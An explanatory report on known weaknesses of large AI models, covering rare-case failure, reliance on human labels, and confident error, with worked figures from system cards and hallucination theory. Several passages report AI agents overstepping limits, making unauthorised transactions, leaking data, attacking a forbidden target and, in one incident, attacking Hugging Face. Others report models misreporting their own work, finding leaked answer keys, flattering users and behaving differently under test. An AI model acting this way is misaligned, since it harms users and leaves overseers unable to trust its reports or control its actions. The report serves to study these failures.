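# Known limitations of large AI models: rare-case failure, dependence on human labels and confident error

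## Three weaknesses and the documents that admit them

A large AI model is a neural network trained on a very large body of data and used for many purposes. The best-known kind is the language model, which produces text; other kinds work on images and text together. The companies and researchers who build these models also publish accounts of the models' weaknesses, and three appear repeatedly. Models fail on unusual inputs, including some where a mistake has serious consequences. Their quality depends on the judgement of people, who are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. They also state false answers as confidently as true ones. Each weakness is related to how developers build the models.

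### How developers make a large model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for the company's flagship model. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 8% gives 2.53. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalty. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, explains that nobody has to label anything at this stage because the text already contains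 the correct next token.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If given an instruction, the model may well continue it as if it were the opening of a document. Patterns also appear in the output about as often as they do in the training text, so rare patterns stay rare.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific review of that name, developers increasingly concentrate their efforts to improve capabilities on this stage. It usually begins with more next-token prediction, this time on examples of instructions paired with good answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned from roughly 13,000 such examples written by people. Developers now often use millions, according to Barolo, and mix human writing with text generated by other models.

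Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps:

1. People rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmlessness.
2. Where several people have ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which can put a score on any output whatever.
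4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

The third step is meant to save money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for the human graders, whom the developer would otherwise have to consult constantly. Some newer methods drop the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, but they still need a source of comparisons.

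A computer can grade some tasks by running a program against tests or comparing the answer to a sum with the known result. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) credits training on such grades with substantial gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and code. It calls tasks that nobody can check easily and objectively "fuzzy", and for these it remains unclear how developers could match expert human supervision, let alone surpass it.

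Human labels enter a model's development late, but in several places. A human label is any judgement by a person that a developer uses to train or grade a model, such as a category, a preference between two answers, a scoring rubric or an answer key. Even an automatic checker needs a person to write the problem and decide what counts as solving it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures. OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

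### What a confidence is

The word "confidence" has two meanings. One is the probability a model internally assigns to a piece of text. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The 8% doesn't measure doubt about any fact, because the probability is split among many suitable continuations.

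The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each conditional on the parts before it. Suppose a model answers a question with a date and assigns 0.6 to the day, 0.5 to the month given that day, and 0.9 to the year given both. The probability of the whole date is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.27. If the model could equally have written the same date in another format, some of the date's total probability goes to that other string. The probability of a string of words is therefore an imperfect guide to the probability that the claim is true. Post-training shifts these numbers further, because it is designed to raise the probability of answers that graders prefer.

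The other kind of confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words, such as "I am 90% sure" or "this may be wrong". A flat statement also implies certainty. Most users see only this kind. The two kinds can differ, and either can be misplaced. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

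### The three weaknesses

The first weakness is failure on rare cases, or tail cases, which are inputs of a kind that seldom appears in the training data, in tests or in use. As an invented example, suppose an aching jaw after cold drinks were the first sign of a dangerous blood disorder in one patient out of many thousands. The training text would contain many pages that trace an aching jaw to bad teeth, but only a handful of case reports that link it to the disorder. A patient with the disorder describes the symptom, and the model sends her to a dentist. That advice is sound for nearly everyone who types that question, so the failure would barely lower the average score over all such questions.

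Rare requests are not always high-stakes, and high-stakes requests are not always rare. Few people ask for a limerick in Faroese about value-added tax, and a bad one harms nobody. A wrong answer about the safe dose of a common painkiller can injure someone, but the web has many answers to that question. The worry concerns inputs that are both rare and high-stakes, like the patient with the jaw. Developers know that training data is limited in some areas, and OpenAI uses models to generate additional examples for domains, languages and tasks where specialised data is "comparatively scarce". Rare cases are also difficult to test. A test set that mirrors ordinary use will contain almost none of them, and adding many makes it unrepresentative of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, cautions that its tests for users under 18 concentrate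 on difficult cases and long-tail risks, so their scores do not estimate how often bad behaviour occurs in typical use.

The second weakness is dependence on human labels, whose quality and coverage limit how good a model can become, or how well anyone can know how good it is. For example, a user asks for an opinion on his plan for a café. One draft answer points out that the rent exceeds the expected takings, while the other calls the plan exciting and suggests a name. A grader rushing through many such pairs prefers the second. If enough graders do the same, the reward model gives high scores to flattery, and the language model learns to flatter. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Barolo treats it as a natural result of rewarding a model for being agreeable.

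Whether the café grader made a mistake depends on what her job was. Coyne distinguishes three roles a grader can play. She may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for. She may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true. Or she may have the authority, as a member of a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. Her choice was bad evidence about whether the plan was sound, but it accurately reported which answer she liked better, and that was all the developer asked for if the instructions requested only a preference. Coyne complains that developers seldom make clear which role they want graders to play.

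The role a label plays also determines how one could catch a bad one. Agreement among graders is a sensible check when there is a fact to agree on, but a poor one when the aim is to record how opinion differs. Even where there is something to agree on, agreement takes work. For *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of language models (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two professors and two students, all specialists, read abstracts in or near their own field and rated on a six-point scale how much each paper discussed such limitations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.27 to 0.57 after further rounds of discussion and clearer guidelines.

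The third weakness is confident error. Suppose a user asks when the footbridge in a small town opened, and the model replies, with no hint of doubt, that it opened on 14 May 1887. The bridge opened in 1891. A plausible false statement by a model is usually called a hallucination, and it is a confident error when the model expresses no doubt. If the model had added that the date was a guess, the reply would still have been false, but the user would have known to look it up. A model that assigns 99% probability to the wrong category for an X-ray also makes a confident error.

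In practice, the three weaknesses occur together. The patient with the jaw problem encounters a rare-case failure. If the answer mentions only teeth and expresses no uncertainty, it is also a confident error. Dependence on human labels contributes too, because a grader without specialist training would probably have approved that answer if shown it beforehand.

### Where the admissions appear

Research papers are the most plentiful source. Many include a section on the limitations of their own work, and some are entirely about limitations. Kostikova and colleagues searched nearly 250,000 papers published between 2022 and early 2025 and found 14,648 whose abstracts discuss the limitations of language models. Such papers made up over 30% of papers on language models in the first quarter of 2025. Reasoning was the most common subject, followed by generalization (how a model copes with material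 unlike its training data), hallucination, bias and security. The count measures what researchers write about, which is only loosely related to how often models fail.

A model card is a form that developers fill in about a particular model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, proposing that every released model come with one or two pages on its intended uses, its test results and, under the last heading, "Caveats and Recommendations". The proposal responded to systematic errors that had come to light only after models were in use and the people affected had complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure can hide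 such failures, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Developers have adopted model cards more readily than they have supplied the information meant to go in them. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found that descriptions of the factors affecting a model's accuracy were scarce.

A system card also covers the product around the model, including the filters, interface and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Meta's work on "System-Level Transparency", which was based on the premise that risk arises in the whole system rather than in the model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models. Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose. No one enforces these names. The change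 log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that "model card" was corrected to "system card" on one page, but a few lines later it refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

These documents have grown much longer since 2018, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. System cards also change after publication. Six days after the Astra card appeared, OpenAI expanded its explanation of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who cites a system card should probably give the version's date.

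Incident reports start from a single failure and trace back what the system did and why. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Astra card describes the stricter controls on training and evaluation that OpenAI adopted afterwards. Unlike a limitations section, an incident report is usually an admission that the event forced the developer to make.

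Finally, some documents exist because a law requires them. The EU's AI Act requires the public summary of training content in which OpenAI gave the figure of 10 trillion tokens above. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a similar layout. OpenAI's summary has no heading for weaknesses, and its remark about scarce data appears in a box about synthetic text. Readers of such filings have to look for weaknesses in sections on other subjects, as in this case.

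### When a weakness is systemic

A weakness is systemic if it recurs across models, developers and tasks because of something they share, such as a training method or a way of testing. Recurrence without a known common cause might be coincidence, and a weakness that shows up in only one task is a local defect even if its cause is shared.

Until recently, language models could not count the letter *r* in "strawberry" and confidently gave a wrong number. Barolo attributes this to tokens: the model receives the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. Models from different developers share that design, so it should cause trouble in any task that depends on spelling. If it does, the weakness is systemic. By contrast, the Astra card includes a correction to the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, which OpenAI revised because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. That was an error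 in one company's evaluation of one model, and it supports no conclusion about anyone else's.

A systemic weakness can lessen over time. Newer models can count the letters in "strawberry", and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the international safety review, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. A weakness can shrink everywhere at once and still have a single cause. A general improvement after a change in training would be some evidence that the cause was shared.

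No single kind of evidence can settle both halves of the test. Developers' own statements show which faults the people with the fullest access to a model found and were willing to publish. Theory can establish whether a training method must produce a fault, but only under stated assumptions, and it may reveal little about the size of the fault in an actual product. Experiments can measure that size, and the better ones alter the suspected cause to see whether the fault changes with it. But experimenters choose the conditions, so finding out whether the fault reaches anyone and how it harms them requires observing deployed systems through incidents, court cases and usage figures. Audits of disclosure examine whether a weakness missing from a developer's documents is absent from the model or was just never written down.

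## What developers say about their own models

### Rare inputs

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture. To sort photographs of dogs by breed, a user can write a caption for each breed, such as "a photo of a beagle", and choose the one that scores highest for each photograph. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that CLIP did as well on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as an established network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

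"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", OpenAI's paper on CLIP, reports in its limitations section that the model recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a set of small grey images commonly used to practise machine learning. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers available, did better. The comparison was a little unfair to CLIP because the simpler classifier had trained on thousands of labelled digits, but 88% is still a poor score on a task that researchers had long considered solved.

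To find the cause, Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images resembling MNIST digits and found almost none. The data did contain plenty of digitally rendered text, which CLIP read well. They concluded that CLIP still had the tendency of neural networks to fail on unfamiliar material. Training on a huge and varied dataset only leaves less material unfamiliar, and they called it a "naive assumption" that such a dataset would cover everything. This admission is unusually useful because it includes a measured failure, a baseline and a check on the suspected cause, although they didn't test whether adding digits to the training data would fix the failure. The example also shows that inputs as common in daily life as handwritten digits can be rare in a model's training data.

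Developers of current language models mostly use deliberately hard tests to examine how their models handle rare inputs. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded well. Its tests for users under 18 cover six subjects, including self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI warns that scores on these tests, the main benchmarks and its simulated conversations about mental health do not estimate how often bad behaviour occurs.

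The warnings matter because the same score can go with very different amounts of harm. Suppose a model fails 20% of a set of hard cases. If such cases make up one conversation in 100, the model fails in this way once in every 500 conversations, but if they make up one in 10,000, it fails once in 50,000. OpenAI publishes the scores without saying how common the hard cases are, so a reader cannot calculate how often these failures occur.

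OpenAI also simulated Astra's performance on more than 54,000 ordinary tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often the model overstepped its instructions. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low. The sample resembles real use, but only by OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI cautions that use outside the company differs.

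Some of the failures that developers report involve high stakes. In simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for Sol. Astra's rate fell to 4.3% when OpenAI added a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The policy barely changed the rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the percentages again don't show how often mistakes would happen in a real office.

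Anthropic has reported that some of its models got worse on sensitive subjects. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported regressions in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It addressed them largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, in its claude.ai app, and said it was working on a fix in training for future releases. The new prompt protects people who use the app, but companies that build their own products on the models have to write their own instructions. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model had regressed in long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. When working as an agent, the model also refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

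The Opus 5.5 card also contains an admission that is less awkward for the company than the one about self-harm. Anthropic judged that the model lacks the capabilities it associates with making novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because the model showed no improvement in several weaknesses that had led to the same judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic has a reason to look for them and publish them because they support a lower risk rating, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

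### Human labels

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it had screened partly for their ability to recognise harmful text, to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors whose rankings went into training agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group, which produced no training data, agreed about 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

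In most comparisons, only one contractor gave a judgement, because more judgements would have cost more. A rough calculation can estimate how often that contractor would disagree with the majority. It treats each comparison as a choice between two answers, where *p* is the chance that a contractor prefers the answer most of the group would prefer. Two contractors agree if both side with the majority or both side against it, so the rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.726, the exact figure for the first group, gives a *p* of about 0.84, so a single contractor would disagree with the majority in about one comparison in six. If some comparisons are harder than others, the same rate of agreement implies more frequent disagreement with the majority.

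With only one judgement per comparison, nobody can tell whether those departures are mistakes. A contractor may have missed a factual error, or may simply have liked the shorter answer. Ouyang and colleagues noted that labelling comparisons more than once would help to identify where contractors disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases. They also acknowledged that a small, mostly English-speaking group of contractors could not represent everyone who would use the model.

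Developers now use models as graders too. For HealthBench, the medical test in the Astra card, physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each question, and a model checks answers against them. OpenAI acknowledges that this system can reward length. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, even if the extra text doesn't help anybody. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length. On the main version of HealthBench, an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer answers lose 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 extra characters, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

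The length adjustment changes which model wins. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters. The adjustment lowers its score by 1.9 points, to 56.5, for the excess of 313 characters. Astra scored 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760 characters, and the adjustment raises its score by 1.4 points, to 58.3. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by 1.5 points before the adjustment and trails by 1.8 after it. A ranking that depends on the adjustment is weak evidence that Astra gives better medical answers, although correcting for padding is reasonable and OpenAI publishes the raw scores and average lengths so that readers can undo the correction. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, Astra leads both before and after adjustment.

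OpenAI also believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. Near such a ceiling, flaws in the criteria and the grading outweigh the remaining differences between models, so scores no longer show which model is better. Astra scored only 58.3 out of 100 on the original version. On the Consensus version, all five OpenAI models in the comparison scored between 95.1 and 95.6. The labels may still be good enough to identify a bad model, but they have largely stopped distinguishing among good ones.

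An answer key can also fail because its writers did not foresee a solution. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, describes a test in which the model acts as an airline's customer service agent. Customers asked for ticket changes that the airline's policy did not allow, and the correct response under the rubric was to refuse. The model found that the policy let a customer upgrade the ticket first and change it afterwards, and it lost marks for offering this. Anthropic's announcement presented the same behaviour as creative problem-solving. An airline might object to it, and when Anthropic stated the policy's purpose more explicitly, the model stopped using the loophole. The low score was evidence that the rubric and the written policy did not match, but it did not show which of them was at fault.

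Answers to test questions can also leak onto the web. According to the change log for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after discovering that the model had reached some answers in ways the test did not intend. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems, and the model still got eight right. The test was faulty even though its labels were correct, because on the other three problems a right answer had shown only that the model could find the answer key.

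Graders can also misjudge confidence. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card for that model showed more overconfident answers, and that OpenAI suspected false positives in its own measurement. If so, the grader wrongly marked some answers as overconfident. To find out, people would have to check a sample of the grader's decisions, which would bring back the cost of human labeling that led OpenAI to use one contractor per comparison in 2022.

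### Confident error

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI warned that the model could be "confidently wrong in its predictions" and did not check its work when it was likely to make a mistake. It advised great care in high-stakes uses, with human review or no use at all where necessary. It also reported that post-training had made the model's probabilities less well calibrated. The accompanying system card argued that hallucinations may become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who find it reliable on familiar subjects will trust it on unfamiliar ones. If so, a lower rate of false answers might not reduce harm proportionately, since users will check fewer of the false answers that remain.

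The 2023 warning described the kind of error users should expect, and for Astra, OpenAI also published a test of how often errors occur. It took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than Sol, with the clearest gains at the settings that allow the least time for reasoning. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

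That caution concerns the absolute rates, but the comparison between models may also be flawed. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but different questions. If both are then tested only on the questions that the first got wrong, the second will look far better, although it's no more accurate overall. The test is biased towards Astra in this way if many of the flagged conversations came from Sol. If they all came from older models, the comparison is roughly fair. OpenAI refers only to "prior models", so it's unclear which is the case. The set also excludes any false answer that its reader believed, because users flag only the errors they notice. The GPT-4 warning was mainly about those undetected errors.

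OpenAI's launch post for Astra also listed a hallucination rate, which changed and then changed back within about a day. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. The first five copies, from the afternoon of 3 September, listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m. listed 2% and 9.4%. By the next evening, both rates had returned to their original values. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the original figures and nearly five times Astra's in the 5:20 p.m. copy.

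OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That much noise is tolerable in a score of 60% but large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. With 500 items, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 1.8 percentage points either side of 4.2%, compared with about 0.6 for 5,000 items.

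Reuel and Hardy suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get flattering scores. The revisions are weak evidence for that because they went in both directions. Between versions of the post, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional, one from 56.6% to 58.1% and the other from 54.5% to 56.4%.

A model can also be confidently wrong about its own work. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as a claim to have run a check that never took place. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention the problem in its final answer about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it uses in its products to discourage such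 behaviour, so the results reflect the models' tendencies more than a ChatGPT user's experience.

Anthropic tests for a similar fault called input hallucination, which concerns what the model has been given rather than facts about the world. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests for both input and factual hallucination, along with others in which a question contains a false premise or a user presses the model to give way. The factual tests count an admission of uncertainty separately from a wrong answer, because counting them together would give a model no credit for admitting ignorance. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, though its false-premise results are not comparable with those in earlier cards.

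Anthropic's definition of honesty also requires a model to express appropriate uncertainty while avoiding vague, noncommittal answers, so a model can't fix overconfidence by hedging everything. These two requirements can conflict. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered users much less than its predecessor, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which are roughly the opposite of flattery.

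Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) opens by saying that model cards provide essential information, including "known limitations". The card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest leading model, runs to 14 pages. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, it lists the general limitations of frontier models, "such as hallucinations", and occasional slowdowns and timeouts. It also warns that the model's knowledge, which ends in March 2026, may be less current in some domains. The remark about hallucinations would apply equally to any competitor's model and doesn't help a user decide when to distrust an answer.

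Google's separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more detailed and covers safeguards, misuse in areas such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and tests by outside groups. thezvi reports that hallucinations are down, but objects that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scores better. He considers the sycophancy results the clearest example. If he is right, every comparison could be accurate even if Argon is worse than one of the earlier models on some measures. A reader would need all three models' scores on every measure to find out.

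### Corrections after publication

The numbers in a card can be wrong for weeks. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September 2026, 19 days after it published the card. The change log entry doesn't give the old scores, so a reader can't tell from it whether they were too high.

The revision of 9 September concerned how to interpret the results. One test gives the model an extremely hard hacking exercise and plants an easier target, which the model has no permission to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI now cautions that Astra's attack rate of zero is limited evidence about whether it respects such boundaries in other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services in unusually difficult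 exercises.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, summarises Astra's improved alignment in the card's earlier wording. The card now includes a further sentence, missing from the overview, that directs readers to the limits of the tests, including the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Someone who read only the shorter overview would see the favourable results without this qualification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) does qualify its account of a broadened set of alignment tests, but only with the remark that the testing "still has limits" and a link to the full card.

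In the change log for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a false statement about the use of ARC-AGI-1 data in training. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that developers use to compare models' reasoning. Such an error can lead readers to misinterpret an accurate score, because a good result is less surprising if the model has trained on similar puzzles. Outsiders are unlikely to catch the error because they cannot inspect the training data.

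A change log at least shows readers that something has changed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of its model cards, gives a single date for each card. For Gemini 4 Argon, that date is 13 October 2026 and is marked as an update, but the index doesn't show what changed.

### Comparing developers

Hallucination rates from different companies can't simply be compared to rank their models. OpenAI's 4.2% for Astra comes from the company's own test, on questions that outsiders can't examine. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra a hallucination rate of 54% and Gemini 4 Argon one of 15%, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, when it fails to give the right one. A model that answers nearly every question correctly and always guesses at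 the rest can score badly on this measure while giving very few false answers overall.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers 96 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other four, while Model B answers 60 correctly, gets six wrong and declines to answer 34. The hallucination rate is 4% for A and 6% for B when counted over all questions, but 100% for A and 15% for B when counted over only the questions each failed to answer correctly. A user who can check answers might prefer A, while one who can't might prefer B because it declines some questions.

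Even one tester's figure for one model can change with the test or the model's settings. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* later listed Argon, at its "High" setting, with a hallucination rate of 4%. That is almost the same as OpenAI's figure for Astra, but the two figures measure different things.

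## Theory: why models guess, and why rare facts suffer most

Developers' documents report how often models answer wrongly but seldom explain why a model guesses when it lacks the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation. It argues that pretraining pushes a model towards plausible falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could correct this, but most tests reward guessing, so developers who want good scores have a reason not to correct it.

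### Writing and judging

The argument about pretraining compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that is bad at judging validity is also bad at writing valid statements, provided it is calibrated in a sense explained below.

Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The symbols |V| and |E| stand for the number of statements in each. The training text contains only valid statements, which is a generous assumption. Any language model can now serve as a judge: it accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Half the items in the judge's test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The theorem is:

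err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong (IIV stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and the total probability of those same statements in real text.

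The proof treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up 40% of real text, which is 20% of the test. If δ is small, about 40% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the judge's mistakes on 20% of the test also imply errors in about 40% of the model's output.

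The bound is nearly exact in the case of a single birthday. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

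If the model instead always names the same wrong date, δ is 1 and the bound drops to zero, even though the model is wrong every time. A large δ allows a low error rate but doesn't cause one.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. One way to adjust a model is to multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1. If this adjustment would reduce the average penalty for poor predictions, training can still improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the penalty changes under this adjustment, so it should be near zero once training has settled. The argument doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time or on any particular kind of neural network.

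Judging can be hard for several reasons, and each produces a different kind of error. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows learnable patterns. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

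Miscounted letters, as in "strawberry", may be a similar case. In ten trials in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. A better model can therefore fix some errors without better data, though it can't supply a birthday that the data neither contains nor implies.

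### Facts that appear only once

The theory estimates the number of such facts using a method that Alan Turing devised for calculating the chance of seeing something new. Suppose a birdwatcher records 200 birds on a walk, and ten belong to species she saw only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on her list is 10/200, or 5%. Many single sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

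*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applied this idea to facts in training text. The 2025 paper extends that result to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". It defines the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, leaving out examples where the response is "I don't know". If one person's birthday appears in eight of ten examples and two other people's appear once each, sr is 0.2, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once.

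The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. For birthdays, min|E| is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. Suppose sr is 0.20. With N = 1 million, the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or about 0.118, and the bound is about 0.077 − δ. With N = 100 million, the third term falls to (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015, and the bound is about 0.18 − δ. A well-calibrated base model trained on the larger corpus must get at least about 18% of such questions wrong.

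The smaller corpus gives a weaker guarantee, but it isn't safer. The count of singletons only estimates how much is missing, and chance can distort that estimate in a small sample. The theorem therefore subtracts a generous allowance for chance, so that the bound holds 99% of the time. This allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, it cancels the whole 20% and the bound is uninformative.

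Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and picks at random when it has never seen a question answered. Its error rate would probably be no more than about 21% with a million examples and 20% with 100 million, so the 20% figure is close to the best lower bound that anyone could prove in this setting. All its errors concern facts missing from its training data, and the singletons only indicate how many such facts there are. A real neural network may also fail to retain a fact that appeared only once in its training data, which would add errors.

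The rate applies when users ask about each subject as often as it appears in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, the model will probably do worse.

The original 2024 bound is useless for birthdays. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82, far more than a singleton rate of 0.20. The formula suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate which sandwich where, when and why. The newer version replaces the 300 with a 2 but includes a larger allowance for chance.

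The theorem assumes that answers are random and independent, so it applies to an unlisted birthday but not necessarily to the patient whose aching jaw signals a blood disorder. If biology connects the symptom to the disorder, a model might infer the link from other medical knowledge. The model may well fail anyway, but no theorem here proves that it must.

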